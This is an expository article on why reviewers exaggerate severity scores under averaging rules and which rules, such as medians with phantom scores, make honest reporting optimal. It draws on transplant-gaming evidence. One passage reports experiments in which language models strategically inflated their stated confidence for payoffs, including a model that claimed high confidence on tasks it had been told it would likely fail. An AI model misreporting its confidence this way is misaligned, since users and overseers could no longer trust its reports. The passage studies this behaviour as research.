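# Why Reviewers Exaggerate Severity When They Know How Their Scores Are Combined

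## What is severity inflation, and why would a reviewer engage in it?

Severity inflation is reporting a problem as more serious than one believes it is in order to change the outcome. It can arise wherever a fixed procedure combines several people's ratings of how bad something is into one result. Referees give such ratings when they score a paper's faults, engineers when they score a software defect, and hospitals when they classify patients by urgency. Research on severity inflation is scattered across economics, computer science and medicine, under names such as strategic voting, misreporting and gaming.

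Suppose three reviewers score a defect from 0 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), and their team acts on the mean. Two of them have given it a 4. The third, Ana, can see their scores and thinks the defect deserves a 6. If she writes 6, the mean is 14/3, or about 4.7. If she writes 10, the mean is 18/3, which is exactly 6. Ana can therefore get the result she thinks is right by exaggerating her own score.

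### The terms

Ana's *belief* is the severity she thinks the defect has (6), and her *report* is the number she hands in (10). The *aggregation rule* is the fixed procedure that combines the reports into one result, here the mean. Her *preferred result* is the combined score she would most like to see. Here it equals her belief, and much of the theory assumes that it always does, but the two can differ. A reviewer may think a defect is a 4 and still want a result of 9, because a 9 would bring in two more engineers. *Severity inflation* is a report above the reviewer's belief, whatever the preferred result. A report below the belief is *understatement*.

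Ana has *single-peaked preferences* if she likes a result less the further it lies from her preferred result in either direction. For example, if she likes 6 best, she prefers 5 to 4 and 7 to 9. Not everyone has such preferences. An engineer who thinks a half-hearted patch is worse than no patch might like 6 best but prefer 0 to 3, even though 3 is closer to 6.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports in which no reviewer can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the other two reviewers want a result of 4. If the reports are 10, 4 and 4, the mean is 6, and either of them could bring it closer to 4 by scoring lower, so this is not an equilibrium. The reports 10, 2 and 0 are an equilibrium because their mean is 4, which the other two want, and Ana is already at the top of the scale. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that averaging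 has only one equilibrium result for any given set of voters, and that most votes in equilibrium are at one end of the scale or the other.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no reviewer can ever gain by reporting anything other than the result they prefer, whatever the others report. Ana's 10 shows that the mean is not strategy-proof, since one counterexample is enough. The median, or middle score, is 4 whether she writes 6 or 10, and it is strategy-proof for reviewers with single-peaked preferences. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, define the property in much the same way, as referees being unable to pull the aggregate closer to their own recommendations by misreporting them. That definition assumes that a referee's sincere recommendation is also the result the referee wants. When the two differ, a strategy-proof rule gives reviewers no reason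 to misreport what they want, but what they want may not match what they believe. A reviewer who thinks the severity is 4 but wants a result of 9 will still inflate by reporting 9 under the median.

Different fields run their scales in opposite directions, so here high severity always means a worse problem. A harsh review of a paper and a low credit grade for a bond both report high severity. What finance calls "rating inflation", giving bonds better grades than they deserve, therefore understates severity. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that mirrors Ana's. An evaluator thinks a chatbot's answer deserves a 3 for quality on a scale from 0 to 10, and suspects that two others will each give it a 6. Entering 0 instead of 3 lowers the mean from 5 to 4, which is closer to the evaluator's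 real opinion. This is also severity inflation, because scoring quality below one's real opinion means scoring severity above it.

Six aggregation rules matter for what follows. The table applies each of them to Ana's case.

| Rule | How it works | Ana writes 6 | Ana writes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all the scores | 4.7 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest | 4 | 4 |
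| Median | Takes the middle score | 4 | 4 |
| "Any flag blocks" | Stops the release if even one reviewer objects (here, with an 8 or more) | Release goes ahead | Release stops |
| Cutoff | Triggers action once the combined score reaches a fixed line (here, a mean of 5) | No action | Action |
| Top-K selection | Passes on only the K items with the highest scores (here K is 1, and another defect has a mean of 5) | The other defect goes forward | Ana's defect goes forward |

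A reviewer is *pivotal* if their report changes the result, given what the others reported. Ana's choice between 6 and 10 doesn't affect the median, but it changes the result under the cutoff, where a 7 would have been enough to raise the mean to 5. In general, when a rule has a sharp threshold, a small exaggeration near it can cause a large change in the outcome.

### Three motives

Ana wants the combined score to match *her own view*. She may well think of her 10 as a service to the team, correcting for something her two colleagues have missed. Conitzer and colleagues similarly describe their evaluator as entering a 0 to "compensate" for the others. This motive limits how far Ana exaggerates, since she does not want a combined score of 10 any more than she wants a 4. If the other two had written 7, she would have needed to write 4 to get her 6, so the same belief would have led her to understate.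 Changing the aggregation rule can remove this motive altogether, because Ana cares only about the combined score.

By contrast, a reviewer who stands to win attention or resources for their own item has no sensible middle value to aim at, because a higher score is always better. Organ transplantation supplies the best-documented cases. Transplant centres report how sick their patients are, and a scarce organ goes to the patient at the top of the list, which is top-K selection with K equal to 1. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked above all others on their local US liver list, and the centre decided whom to admit to intensive care. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, Snyder (2010) recounts press reports that one Chicago programme's "intensive care" patients spent weekends at home, and that one was at dinner in a restaurant when a suitable liver was found. Medicare eventually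 fined the programme's university 2 million dollars.

People can inflate severity through their actions as well as their words. In US heart allocation, a patient's priority depends partly on which device supports the heart, so a clinician can raise the patient's apparent severity by choosing a different device. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, call this the "device game". The device that gives higher priority carries its own medical risks, including bleeding and poor blood supply to the abdominal organs.

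Reviewers may also inflate severity to harm a rival. If only K items are accepted, marking down a competitor's item helps a reviewer's own item as much as overstating its merits would, so a referee who competes with an author has a reason to find the author's errors grave. Using the median score is a weaker defence here. It limits how far a single extreme report can move the result, but a reviewer who wants the result to be as high as possible will still report the highest score. Remedies therefore have to change the evidence behind the scores or what reviewers gain by exaggerating. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend that allocation rules rely on patient features that clinicians cannot easily alter, and that regulators audit a random share of cases and penalise device use without a clinical justification.

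The remaining motive is fear of *blame for a missed harm*. A reviewer who passes a defect that later brings down a service will be blamed, while one who stops a harmless release usually will not, since nobody finds out what would have happened. If a miss is nineteen times as bad for the reviewer as a false alarm, raising the alarm is safer whenever the probability of real harm is above 5%, so a reviewer who thinks the defect is very likely harmless will still call it serious. Anagnostides and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry in decisions about donor hearts. A successful operation adds only marginally to a centre's volume, while a failed one can do disproportionate damage to its public ratings, and there is concern that centres turn down usable organs as a result. This evidence is about accepting or refusing organs, and the paper presents it more as a concern than a finding, so it supports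 the logic of the motive better than it supports any estimate of its size.

Unlike the other two motives, blame attaches to the individual report. A reviewer worried about blame wants a 10 on file under their own name and may not care much about the combined score. Strategy-proofness concerns only what a reviewer can gain through the combined score, so even a rule that makes Ana honest leaves this reviewer with the same incentive to exaggerate. Changing how heavily false alarms are penalized relative to misses, or rewarding reviewers for having been right, would help.

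### Telling strategy from honest error

A severity score of 10 doesn't by itself show that the reviewer exaggerated. The reviewer may sincerely but wrongly believe the defect is catastrophic, which is *miscalibration*, an honest error in a stated severity or probability. Or the reviewer may use the scale differently from other reviewers. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give the example of a lenient reviewer whose scores all fall between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. They also imagine a moderate reviewer whose 0.2 is equivalent to an extreme reviewer's 0.1, but whose 0.3 is equivalent to the extreme reviewer's 0.9.

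Their model of such habits suggests a way to tell them apart from strategy. Each reviewer *j* reports *f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) for an item of true value *x*, where *f<sub>j</sub>* is an unknown function that always increases with *x*. The function can otherwise take any form, but it does not depend on the other reviewers' scores, the aggregation rule or the stakes. Ana's report depends on all of these. To get her 6, she must report 18 minus the sum of the other two scores, which is 10 if both are 4, 6 if both are 6 and 4 if both are 7. A test would therefore hold the facts of the case fixed and change the rule or the stakes. If the reports change, neither a fixed habit nor a fixed error can explain it.

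The cleanest versions of this test use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because an experimenter can control a model's input to a degree impossible with people. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had several models each contribute an item and state the probability that it was relevant. They then held the item, the evidence and that first answer fixed, and asked the same model to report again under different announced payoffs. A neutral condition measured how much the answers drift when nothing is at stake. When the payoff depended on being among the top-K contributions, stated confidence was 0.218 higher than in the neutral condition, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the eligible models crossed the selection threshold.

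Experimenters can also rule out honest error by telling the model the correct answer in advance. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a model its real probability of success on each task. The model earned a fee whenever a user delegated the task to it, and it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. This counts as understatement, since the problem at issue is the risk of failure. A mistaken estimate of its own ability cannot explain the gap, because the model had been given the probability and did not need to estimate it.

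To study this behavior in people, researchers mostly have to wait for a rule to change, as happened with the liver transplant reform of 1 March 2002. From that day, priority followed a score computed from three blood measurements, and being in intensive care no longer counted. Snyder compared the year before with the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though recipients were somewhat sicker on average, with their mean blood score rising from 18.3 to 20.0. Sicker patients should need more intensive care, so a change in the patients is unlikely to explain the drop.

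Differences between areas further support the strategic explanation. The share fell from 26.8% to 14.1% where several centres drew on the same local supply of livers, but only from 13.8% to 10.4% where one centre had the local supply to itself. In the areas with competition, the intensive-care patients who received livers were also much sicker after the reform than before it, as one would expect if centres had stopped admitting relatively healthy people just to move them up the list.

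The evidence from heart transplants is less clear than the evidence from liver transplants. Scanlon and colleagues (2004), in *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?*, found that centres facing more competition listed more of their patients in the most severe category, and that the association was no longer statistically significant after a 1999 policy tightened the listing criteria. When the US rules changed again in 2018, patients on a balloon pump (a temporary device in the aorta) gained a relatively high priority, while patients with a durable implanted pump lost some of theirs. The proportion of patients on balloon pumps rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues interpret this as gaming through the choice of device, and the increase seems too large to be a coincidence, though they acknowledge that some of those patients had good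 medical reasons for the pump. A before-and-after comparison that doesn't measure how sick the patients were can't distinguish gaming from medical need, so the liver study is better evidence in this respect.

A clear result from such a test can show that centres as a group responded to the incentive, but not that any particular admission was dishonest or that the inflation changed who received a liver. Snyder looked for signs that gaming had sent livers to healthier patients in the competitive areas and found none. The likely reason is that each centre pushed its own sickest patients forward, so the exaggerations roughly cancelled out. This would have left the list in much the same order while filling many intensive-care beds for no medical reason.

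## Why does averaging scores reward exaggeration?

The exaggerations roughly cancelled out in the liver market, but they usually don't when a panel averages its scores. A short calculation gives the size and direction of the resulting error. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that every reviewer wants the panel's result to match their own belief.

### One reviewer's best reply

Suppose a panel has *n* members, one of them wants a result of *p*, and the other members' reports add up to *S*. If this reviewer reports *r*, the mean is (*r* + *S*)/*n*. Setting the mean equal to *p* and solving for *r* gives the best reply:

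*r* = *np* − *S*

If the answer is above the top of the scale, the reviewer's best option is the highest score, since any lower score would leave the mean even further below *p*. Similarly, if the answer is below the bottom of the scale, the best option is the lowest score. Ana's numbers give 3 × 6 − 8 = 10, which is the highest score on the scale.

The formula is easier to interpret when written in terms of *m*, the mean of the other *n* − 1 reports:

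*r* = *p* + (*n* − 1)(*p* − *m*)

The reviewer should therefore exaggerate by *n* − 1 times the gap between the result they want and the average of everyone else's scores. The multiplier is needed because averaging dilutes each report, so an extra point on one form moves the mean by only 1/*n*. A reviewer who disagrees by one point has to exaggerate by two points in a panel of three and by nine in a panel of ten. A member of a ten-person panel who wants a 6 when the other nine average 5.5 would need to report 10.5, and so writes 10, the highest score on the form. Renault and Trannoy also derive the reply for weighted means, where a reviewer whose score counts double has less dilution to overcome and needs to exaggerate less.

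To use this formula, a reviewer needs to know only the sum of the other reports, not what the other reviewers believe. As in Ana's case, the formula can lead to understatement as well as inflation. Honesty is the best reply only when the other reports average exactly *p* or when *p* is at an end of the scale.

### When everyone replies

Five reviewers believe a defect deserves scores of 5, 6.5, 7, 8 and 9, respectively. If they all report honestly, the mean is 7.1. They can then see one another's scores and revise their own in turn over repeated rounds, each starting with the reviewer who wants the lowest result.

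| Preferred result | Honest report | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Mean** | 7.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The reports after round 3 are a Nash equilibrium. One reviewer wanted a score of 6.5 throughout, but first reported above 6.5 to offset a colleague's 0 and then below it to offset the 10s.

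Three of the five reviewers end up reporting the maximum, yet the result is below the honest mean because the reviewers who want a high result were already near the top of the scale. Together they can add only 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, while the two who want a lower result can take away 5 + 4 = 9. The net loss of 3 points, spread over five reviewers, lowers the mean by 0.6. The same asymmetry appears if only one reviewer is strategic. The reviewer who wants 9 can raise the mean from 7.1 to 7.3, but the reviewer who wants 5 can lower it to 6.1.

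Exaggeration distorts the individual scores far more than the mean. They are off by 3 points on average, and a manager reading them would see a panel split between "harmless" and "catastrophic" even though the reviewers' honest opinions all lay between 5 and 9.

Renault and Trannoy prove that strategic votes gather at the ends of the scale by considering any set of scores, with mean *y*, where no reviewer can gain by changing their own score. A reviewer who wants a mean above *y* must already be reporting the maximum, since otherwise they could raise their score slightly and bring the mean closer to what they want. Likewise, a reviewer who wants a mean below *y* must be reporting the minimum. Only a reviewer who wants exactly *y* can report anything in between, and if no two reviewers want the same result, there is at most one such reviewer.

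The same conditions explain why only one equilibrium result is possible. In the example, *y* cannot be 7.5, because only two reviewers want more than that, and two 10s produce a mean of 4. It cannot be 6 either, because four reviewers want more than 6, and four 10s produce a mean of at least 8. As *y* rises, fewer reviewers want a higher result, so the mean their scores produce can equal *y* at only one value.

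Some evidence of such extreme reporting comes from outside the laboratory. French firms must pay a training tax, but they may choose which schools or programmes receive it and may divide the money among them. With two possible recipients, the share a firm gives to one is in effect a vote, and the overall split is a weighted mean of the votes. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, observe that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. This fits the theory, although a firm with ties to a single school would do the same without acting strategically.

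### The median inside the mean

One can find the equilibrium result by taking the median of the reviewers' preferred results and *n* − 1 *phantom scores*, without tracing the rounds. The phantom scores are fixed numbers that belong to no reviewer and divide the scale into *n* equal parts. For five reviewers and a scale from 0 to 10, they are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The nine numbers in order are 2, 4, 5, 6, **6.5**, 7, 8, 8, 9, so the equilibrium result is 6.5.

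The phantoms are the panel's means when one, two, three or four reviewers write 10 and the rest write 0. In the example, the three reviewers who want more than 6.5 all write 10, which brings the mean to 6. A fourth 10 would bring it to 8. The reviewer who wants 6.5 can therefore set the mean anywhere from 6 to 8, and sets it at 6.5.

In a very large panel the phantoms fill the whole scale, and the result is 6, for example, if 60% of the reviewers want more than 6. The result depends on how many reviewers want a score above or below it, not on how far away their preferred scores are. This undermines the usual reason for choosing a mean, which is to take account of the size of disagreements. Renault and Trannoy show that, among rules that return the score a unanimous panel wants, the equally weighted mean is the only one whose result never changes when two opinions move by the same amount in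 opposite directions. The mean loses this property when reviewers are strategic. Suppose the reviewer who wanted 9 now wants 10, and the one who wanted 7 now wants 6. The honest mean is still 7.1, but the equilibrium result falls from 6.5 to 6.

How large can the error get? For very large panels Renault and Trannoy put limits on it. Measure the honest mean *μ* and the equilibrium result *y* as fractions of the scale. Then

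1 − √(1 − *μ*) ≤ *y* ≤ √*μ*

With an honest mean of 5 out of 10, the strategic result must lie between about 2.9 and 7.1. The strategic result can differ most from the honest mean, by 2.5 points, when the honest mean is 2.5 or 7.5. Ten reviewers are enough to produce this gap. If five think a defect is harmless and want a 0, and the other five want a 5, the honest mean is 2.5. The second group all write 10, the first group can go no lower than 0, and the result is 5, as the second group wanted. Strategic averaging therefore tends to raise the result when most opinions are low and to lower it when most are high, as they are in the worked example. Reviewers whose preferred results lie far from both ends of the scale have the most room to exaggerate and so the most power.

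Renault and Trannoy do not conclude that the mean is a bad rule. When the honest mean is 5, the median could be anywhere from 0 to 10, while the mean stays within a narrower range even if everyone exaggerates. If three of five reviewers want a 0 and two want a 10, the median is 0 and the two alarmed reviewers have no effect on it. The mean is 4, and nobody can exaggerate because every score is already at an end of the scale. But they also give a case where the median is closer to the honest mean. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 10, 60% of a large panel are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the rest all want 4. The honest mean is 2.8, the median is about 3.3 and the strategic mean is 4. Which rule comes closer to the honest mean depends on the spread of opinions, which an organisation rarely knows when it chooses a rule.

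Replacing the mean with another formula does not avoid the problem. Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, considers every rule that treats reviewers alike, can produce any result on the scale, changes smoothly with each report and always rises when a single report rises. Under any such rule, strategic reporting produces the median of the reviewers' preferred results and *n* − 1 phantoms. The phantoms are again the results when one reviewer, two reviewers and so on write the maximum and everyone else writes the minimum. Suppose a safety team squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root to give high scores more influence. The phantoms are then about 4.5, 6.3, 7.7 and 8.9, and the five reviewers in the example end up at 7. Choosing such a rule means choosing a set of phantoms, and no set will recover the honest mean for every panel. Yamamura finds this partly reassuring,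 since such medians have good properties, and partly a limitation.

### Active expertise

Control theorists in Moscow also arrived at this median by a separate route. From 1969, Vladimir Burkov and his colleagues at the Institute of Control Sciences developed a theory of "active systems", meaning organisations whose members have their own goals and may distort what they tell the people in charge. In the 1980s they applied it to panels of experts, under the name *active expertise*. Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) sets out their solution.

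Suppose the experts are ranked from the lowest preferred result, *p*<sub>1</sub>, to the highest, *p*<sub>n</sub>, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the result when *k* experts report the minimum and the rest report the maximum. The equilibrium result is then the largest of the numbers min(*w*<sub>i−1</sub>, *p*<sub>i</sub>). For the five reviewers, *w*<sub>0</sub> to *w*<sub>4</sub> are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the preferred results are 5, 6.5, 7, 8 and 9. The smaller numbers in each pair are 5, 6.5, 6, 4 and 2, so the equilibrium result is 6.5. Burkov's school called the reviewer who gets exactly the result they want a "dictator", although which reviewer that is depends on the others' opinions.

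The school also concluded that an organisation can ask experts for their preferred results and apply the formula directly, instead of averaging their strategic reports. The outcome is the same, but the experts no longer have a reason to exaggerate, because a median with fixed phantoms is strategy-proof, as Hervé Moulin proved in 1980.

The two literatures did not cite each other in their early years. Novikov, who belongs to the Moscow tradition, accepts that Moulin published his result first. *Application of generalized median schemes* (Burkov, Iskakov and Korgin, 2008) later restated active expertise in Moulin's terms and extended it to experts who score several criteria at once. Novikov reports that, if each criterion has its own fixed scale, an equivalent honest procedure exists in this setting only when the original rule combines the scores for each criterion separately. A form that lets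 a high score for data loss change the weight of the scores for cost would fail this condition.

### Why trimming does not solve the problem

Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". One remedy is to discard the highest and lowest scores before averaging, as figure skating does with its judges' marks. In Ana's panel of three, this removes the incentive to exaggerate, but only because the one score left is the median. With five reviewers, three scores are still averaged, so the incentive returns.

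Trimming protects a panel against a single outlier. If four reviewers write 4 and a fifth writes 10, the plain mean is 5.2 and the trimmed mean is 4. But if one of the four also writes 10, trimming discards only one of the two 10s. The trimmed mean rises to 6, close to the plain mean of 6.4.

A strategic panel can reach this point step by step. Suppose the five reviewers from the worked example begin honestly, with a trimmed mean of 7.17. The reviewers who want 5 and 9 gain nothing by exaggerating, since their scores are already dropped. But the reviewer who wants 8 can raise the result to 7.5 by writing 10. The 10 is then dropped instead of the 9, which gives the reviewer who wants 9 a reason to write 10 as well. The reviewer who wants 6.5 writes 0, so the 5 now counts, and the reviewer who wants 5 soon writes 0 too. When the reviewer who wants 7 responds by writing 10, the scores are 0,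 0, 10, 10 and 10. The rule drops one 0 and one 10, and the result is 20/3, or 6.67.

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, proved that this is the general pattern. Let *n* be odd, and let the rule drop the *t* highest and *t* lowest reports. In equilibrium, everyone who wants more than the result reports the maximum and everyone who wants less reports the minimum, unless the rule trims so much that only the median is left. The result is once more a median with phantoms. As a fraction of the scale, phantom number *j* is

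(*j* − *t*)/(*n* − 2*t*), cut off at 0 and 1

If the rule drops the highest and lowest of five reports, the phantoms are 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. The median of these and the five preferred results is still 6.67. If the rule drops the two highest and two lowest reports, the phantoms are 0, 0, 10 and 10. These cancel out, so the result is the panel's ordinary median, 7.

Trimming therefore changes the result without removing the exaggeration. As *t* grows, the equilibrium either stays where it is or moves away from the middle of the scale towards the median opinion. In the example it goes from 6.5 to 6.67 to 7. When reports are honest, the result doesn't always move this way. For reviewers who want 0, 0, 3, 3.6 and 10, Louis and colleagues calculate that honest reports give a mean of 3.32, a trimmed mean of 2.2 and a median of 3. With strategic reports the corresponding results are 3.6, 3.33 and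 3. Anyone who chooses a trimmed mean for its statistical behaviour is relying on calculations that assume honest scores.

The theorem needs a stronger notion of equilibrium than the one for the plain mean. Under a trimmed mean, if all five reviewers write 3, no single reviewer can change the result, so this is a Nash equilibrium even if they all want a 9. The same is true of any other number, so Nash equilibrium is useless as a prediction. Louis and colleagues instead require that no *group* of reviewers can gain by changing their reports together, a condition called strong equilibrium. For the plain mean the distinction does not matter, because every Nash equilibrium is also strong. For trimmed means we have to assume that reviewers with similar aims will not stay at a result they all dislike. This seems reasonable for a panel that meets regularly or can watch its scores change, and laboratory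 groups that could watch theirs change came close to the predicted results. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for strangers who submit one score each.

Trimmed means have attracted manipulation in practice. LIBOR, for decades a leading benchmark interest rate, was a trimmed mean of banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, note that banks with a stake in the rate had a reason to distort their estimates, and that charges of manipulation ended in huge settlements.

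### Private evidence and counter-exaggeration

All of this assumes that reviewers know, or can discover, what the others will report. This assumption matters little in large panels. Renault and Trannoy cite their earlier proof that the equilibrium there tends to the same value whether or not people know one another's preferences. The assumption matters more in small panels whose members hold different evidence, which Rausser and colleagues model.

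In their model, each reviewer privately observes one aspect of the case, and the truth is the average of all the aspects. One of their examples is a faculty committee deciding how hard to pursue a candidate, with one member looking into research, another into teaching and so on. Each reviewer wants the result to equal the true average plus a personal bias, *k*, which the colleagues know. A reviewer with a positive *k* wants the result to be higher than they believe the evidence warrants.

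The best reply has the same logic as before, except that the reviewer must now estimate what the others will do. Reviewer *r* reports their own observation plus a distortion:

distortion = *nk*<sub>r</sub> + the total amount by which *r* expects the others to understate

The first term is plain exaggeration, multiplied by *n* because of dilution. Rausser and colleagues call the second term *counter-exaggeration*. It offsets the distortions that the reviewer expects from the other reviewers, and it can be large even for a reviewer with no bias.

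Two reviewers with biases of +1 and −1 will keep increasing their distortions unless the permitted scores are limited. If the second is honest, the first adds 2 points. The second then subtracts 4, which is 2 for their own bias and 2 to undo the first reviewer's distortion. The first responds by adding 6, the second by subtracting 8, and so on. No pair of distortions satisfies both reviewers, because the first needs the distortions to add up to 2 and the second needs them to add up to −2. Rausser and colleagues prove that with limits, the game has a single equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation), in which every reviewer, with at most one exception, sometimes hits a limit.

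Because the scale stops at 10, a reviewer who would like to report 12 and one who would like to report 17 both write 10, so their scores no longer show that they saw different things. Rausser and colleagues study a class of games that includes panels with two evenly matched factions. They find that if the scale is narrower than the range of things reviewers might observe, widening it makes reviewers better off on average. Once the scale covers that range, widening it further makes no difference, because reviewers use the extra space to exaggerate more. Some earlier models suggested that narrowing the scale could help, but the reviewers in those models had no known differences in bias and so had little reason to counter-exaggerate.

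A narrower scale can still help a particular panel. Suppose the five reviewers in the worked example know one another's preferred results and must report at least 4. The phantoms become 5.2, 6.4, 7.6 and 8.8, and the result is 7, close to the honest mean of 7.1, because the floor removes most of the two low scorers' room to understate. Renault and Trannoy recommend limits of this kind when average opinion is near one end of the scale, and point out that Spain, Italy and Portugal cap the share of income tax that people can direct to a church or charity. But whoever sets the limit must know in advance which end opinion will be near, because the same floor would force a panel that thought a defect harmless to give it a 4.

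Averaging is riskiest on scales with a floor and no ceiling. Rausser and colleagues find that on these scales the reviewer with the strongest upward bias does best and the one with the strongest downward bias does worst. The full-information case shows why. Suppose the five reviewers have the same preferred results as before, but now estimate the damage from a defect in thousands of dollars, and their manager averages the estimates. Four reviewers write 0, the lowest possible figure. The fifth, who wants 9, writes 45, and the mean is 9.

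## Which rules make an honest score the best choice?

If the manager in the last example had taken the median of the five estimates instead of the mean, the result would have been 7. The fifth reviewer could not have raised it by writing 45, or even 45,000. Under the median, no score gets a reviewer a better result than an honest one. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this in three cases. Suppose Ana has single-peaked preferences and sits on a panel with an odd number of members. When she reports the result she wants, the median is 7.

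If the reviewer wants a median of exactly 7, she already has it. If she wants a lower median, say 5, any other score up to 7 leaves the median unchanged, and a score above 7 either leaves it unchanged or raises it further from 5. If she wants a median above 7, any score of 7 or more changes nothing, and a lower score either leaves the median unchanged or lowers it further from what she wants.

In the panel of five who want 5, 6.5, 7, 8 and 9, the reviewer who wants 5 could raise the median to 8 by writing 10, and the reviewer who wants 9 could lower it to 6.5 by writing 0, but each would be moving the median further from the score they want. The proof doesn't assume that the other reviewers are honest, or that Ana knows anything about them. Under the mean, she had to know or guess the sum of the other scores. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) point out in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness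 under Single-Peakedness* that under the median, honesty remains her best strategy even if her beliefs about her colleagues are wrong.

A rule slightly closer to the mean loses this property. Noothigattu and colleagues consider rules that pick the score with the smallest total distance from the reports, after raising each distance to a power *q*. With *q* = 1 this gives the median, and with *q* = 2 the mean. They use an example with two reviewers to show that every *q* above 1 rewards exaggeration. If one reviewer wants 2, the other wants 0, and both report honestly, the result is 1 by symmetry. If the first reports 4 instead, the result is 2, which is what that reviewer wanted.

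Averaging the two middle scores, the usual convention for panels of even size, fails for a similar reason. If four reviewers want 4, 5, 7 and 9, honest reports give (5 + 7)/2 = 6. The reviewer who wants 7 can write 9, which makes the middle scores 5 and 9 and the result 7. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, note that always taking the lower of the two middle scores, or always the higher, restores the incentive to be honest. Adding one fixed score to make the number of scores odd also does this.

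### Moulin's theorem

That fixed score is called a phantom. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) proved that, when preferences on a single scale are single-peaked and each of *n* reviewers reports only a preferred result, the anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rules are exactly those that take the median of the *n* reports and *n* − 1 phantom scores. A rule is *anonymous* if the result depends on the scores but not on who gave them. It is *efficient* if no other result would suit one reviewer better without suiting another worse, which on a single scale means that the result never lies outside the range of the reviewers' preferred results.

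One half of the theorem follows from the three cases above, because they hold whatever Ana's colleagues write, and a phantom is like a colleague who always writes the same number. The total, 2*n* − 1, is always odd.

The other half is that no other rules qualify, and Jennings and colleagues explain the idea behind it. Suppose a strategy-proof rule gives 7 when Ana reports 5. If she writes 0 instead, the result must still be 7. If it fell to 3, a reviewer who likes 5 best, but minds a result that is too high much more than one that is too low, would gain by writing 0. It also couldn't rise to 8, because a reviewer who wanted 0 would then gain by writing 5. By the same reasoning, anyone who reported more than 7 can move to 10 without changing the result.

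So if the result is not one of the reports, it is the same as if every reviewer had written 0 or 10. Under an anonymous rule, it then depends only on how many wrote 10, so there are *n* + 1 possible numbers, one for each count from 0 to *n*. Efficiency requires the first to be 0 and the last to be 10, and the other *n* − 1 are the phantoms. If the result is one of the reports, that report lies between two neighbouring phantoms and is again the median of the whole list.

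Efficiency matters here because strategy-proofness alone is easy to achieve. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) restates the theorem without efficiency, and the list then has *n* + 1 phantoms. If all of them are 5, the result is 5 whatever scores the panel gives, so nobody can gain by misreporting.

### Choosing the phantoms

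An organisation can make the rule more or less cautious by moving the phantoms. The result reaches a given score when at least *n* of the 2*n* − 1 numbers are that high or higher. Each phantom at or above the score therefore reduces by one the number of reviewers needed to reach it. For the five reviewers who want 5, 6.5, 7, 8 and 9, different phantoms give these results:

| Phantoms | Result | What the rule does |
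|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | Takes the lowest report |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 7 | Takes the ordinary median |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | Takes the second-highest report |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9 | Takes the highest report, so one flag is enough |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | Stays at 6 unless all reports are above it or all are below it |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6.5 | Gives the result that strategic averaging would give |

A team that fears missed harms more than false alarms might use the second-highest report as the final score, so that any two reviewers can secure a high one. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, discuss rules like this, which always take the report at a fixed rank, as a way to find a value that only a minority considers too low.

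A rule can also be more cautious at some points on the scale than at others. Suppose a score of 6 opens an investigation and anything higher takes a service offline. With phantoms of 0, 6, 6 and 10, two of five reviewers can raise the result to 6, but it takes four to raise it further. If the reports are 1, 2, 2, 7 and 8, the ordinary median is 2, while this rule gives 6.

Evenly spread phantoms are the strongest candidate for a neutral default. Jennings and colleagues prove that they give the only strategy-proof rule that is *proportional*, meaning that when every reviewer writes 0 or 10, the result matches the share who wrote 10. If two of five reviewers write 10, the result is 4. Caragiannis and colleagues compared strategy-proof rules by how far their results can be from the average opinion in the population from which a very large panel is drawn. The ordinary median can miss by half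 the length of the scale, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Evenly spread phantoms reduce that maximum error to a quarter of the scale, or 2.5 points, which is the best any choice of phantoms can do.

### When preferences are not single-peaked

The engineer who thinks a half-hearted patch is worse than none likes 6 best but prefers 0 to 3. If two colleagues report 0 and 3, an honest 6 makes the median 3. Reporting 0 instead lowers the median to 0, which the engineer prefers. The engineer gains by understating the score because their preferences have two peaks.

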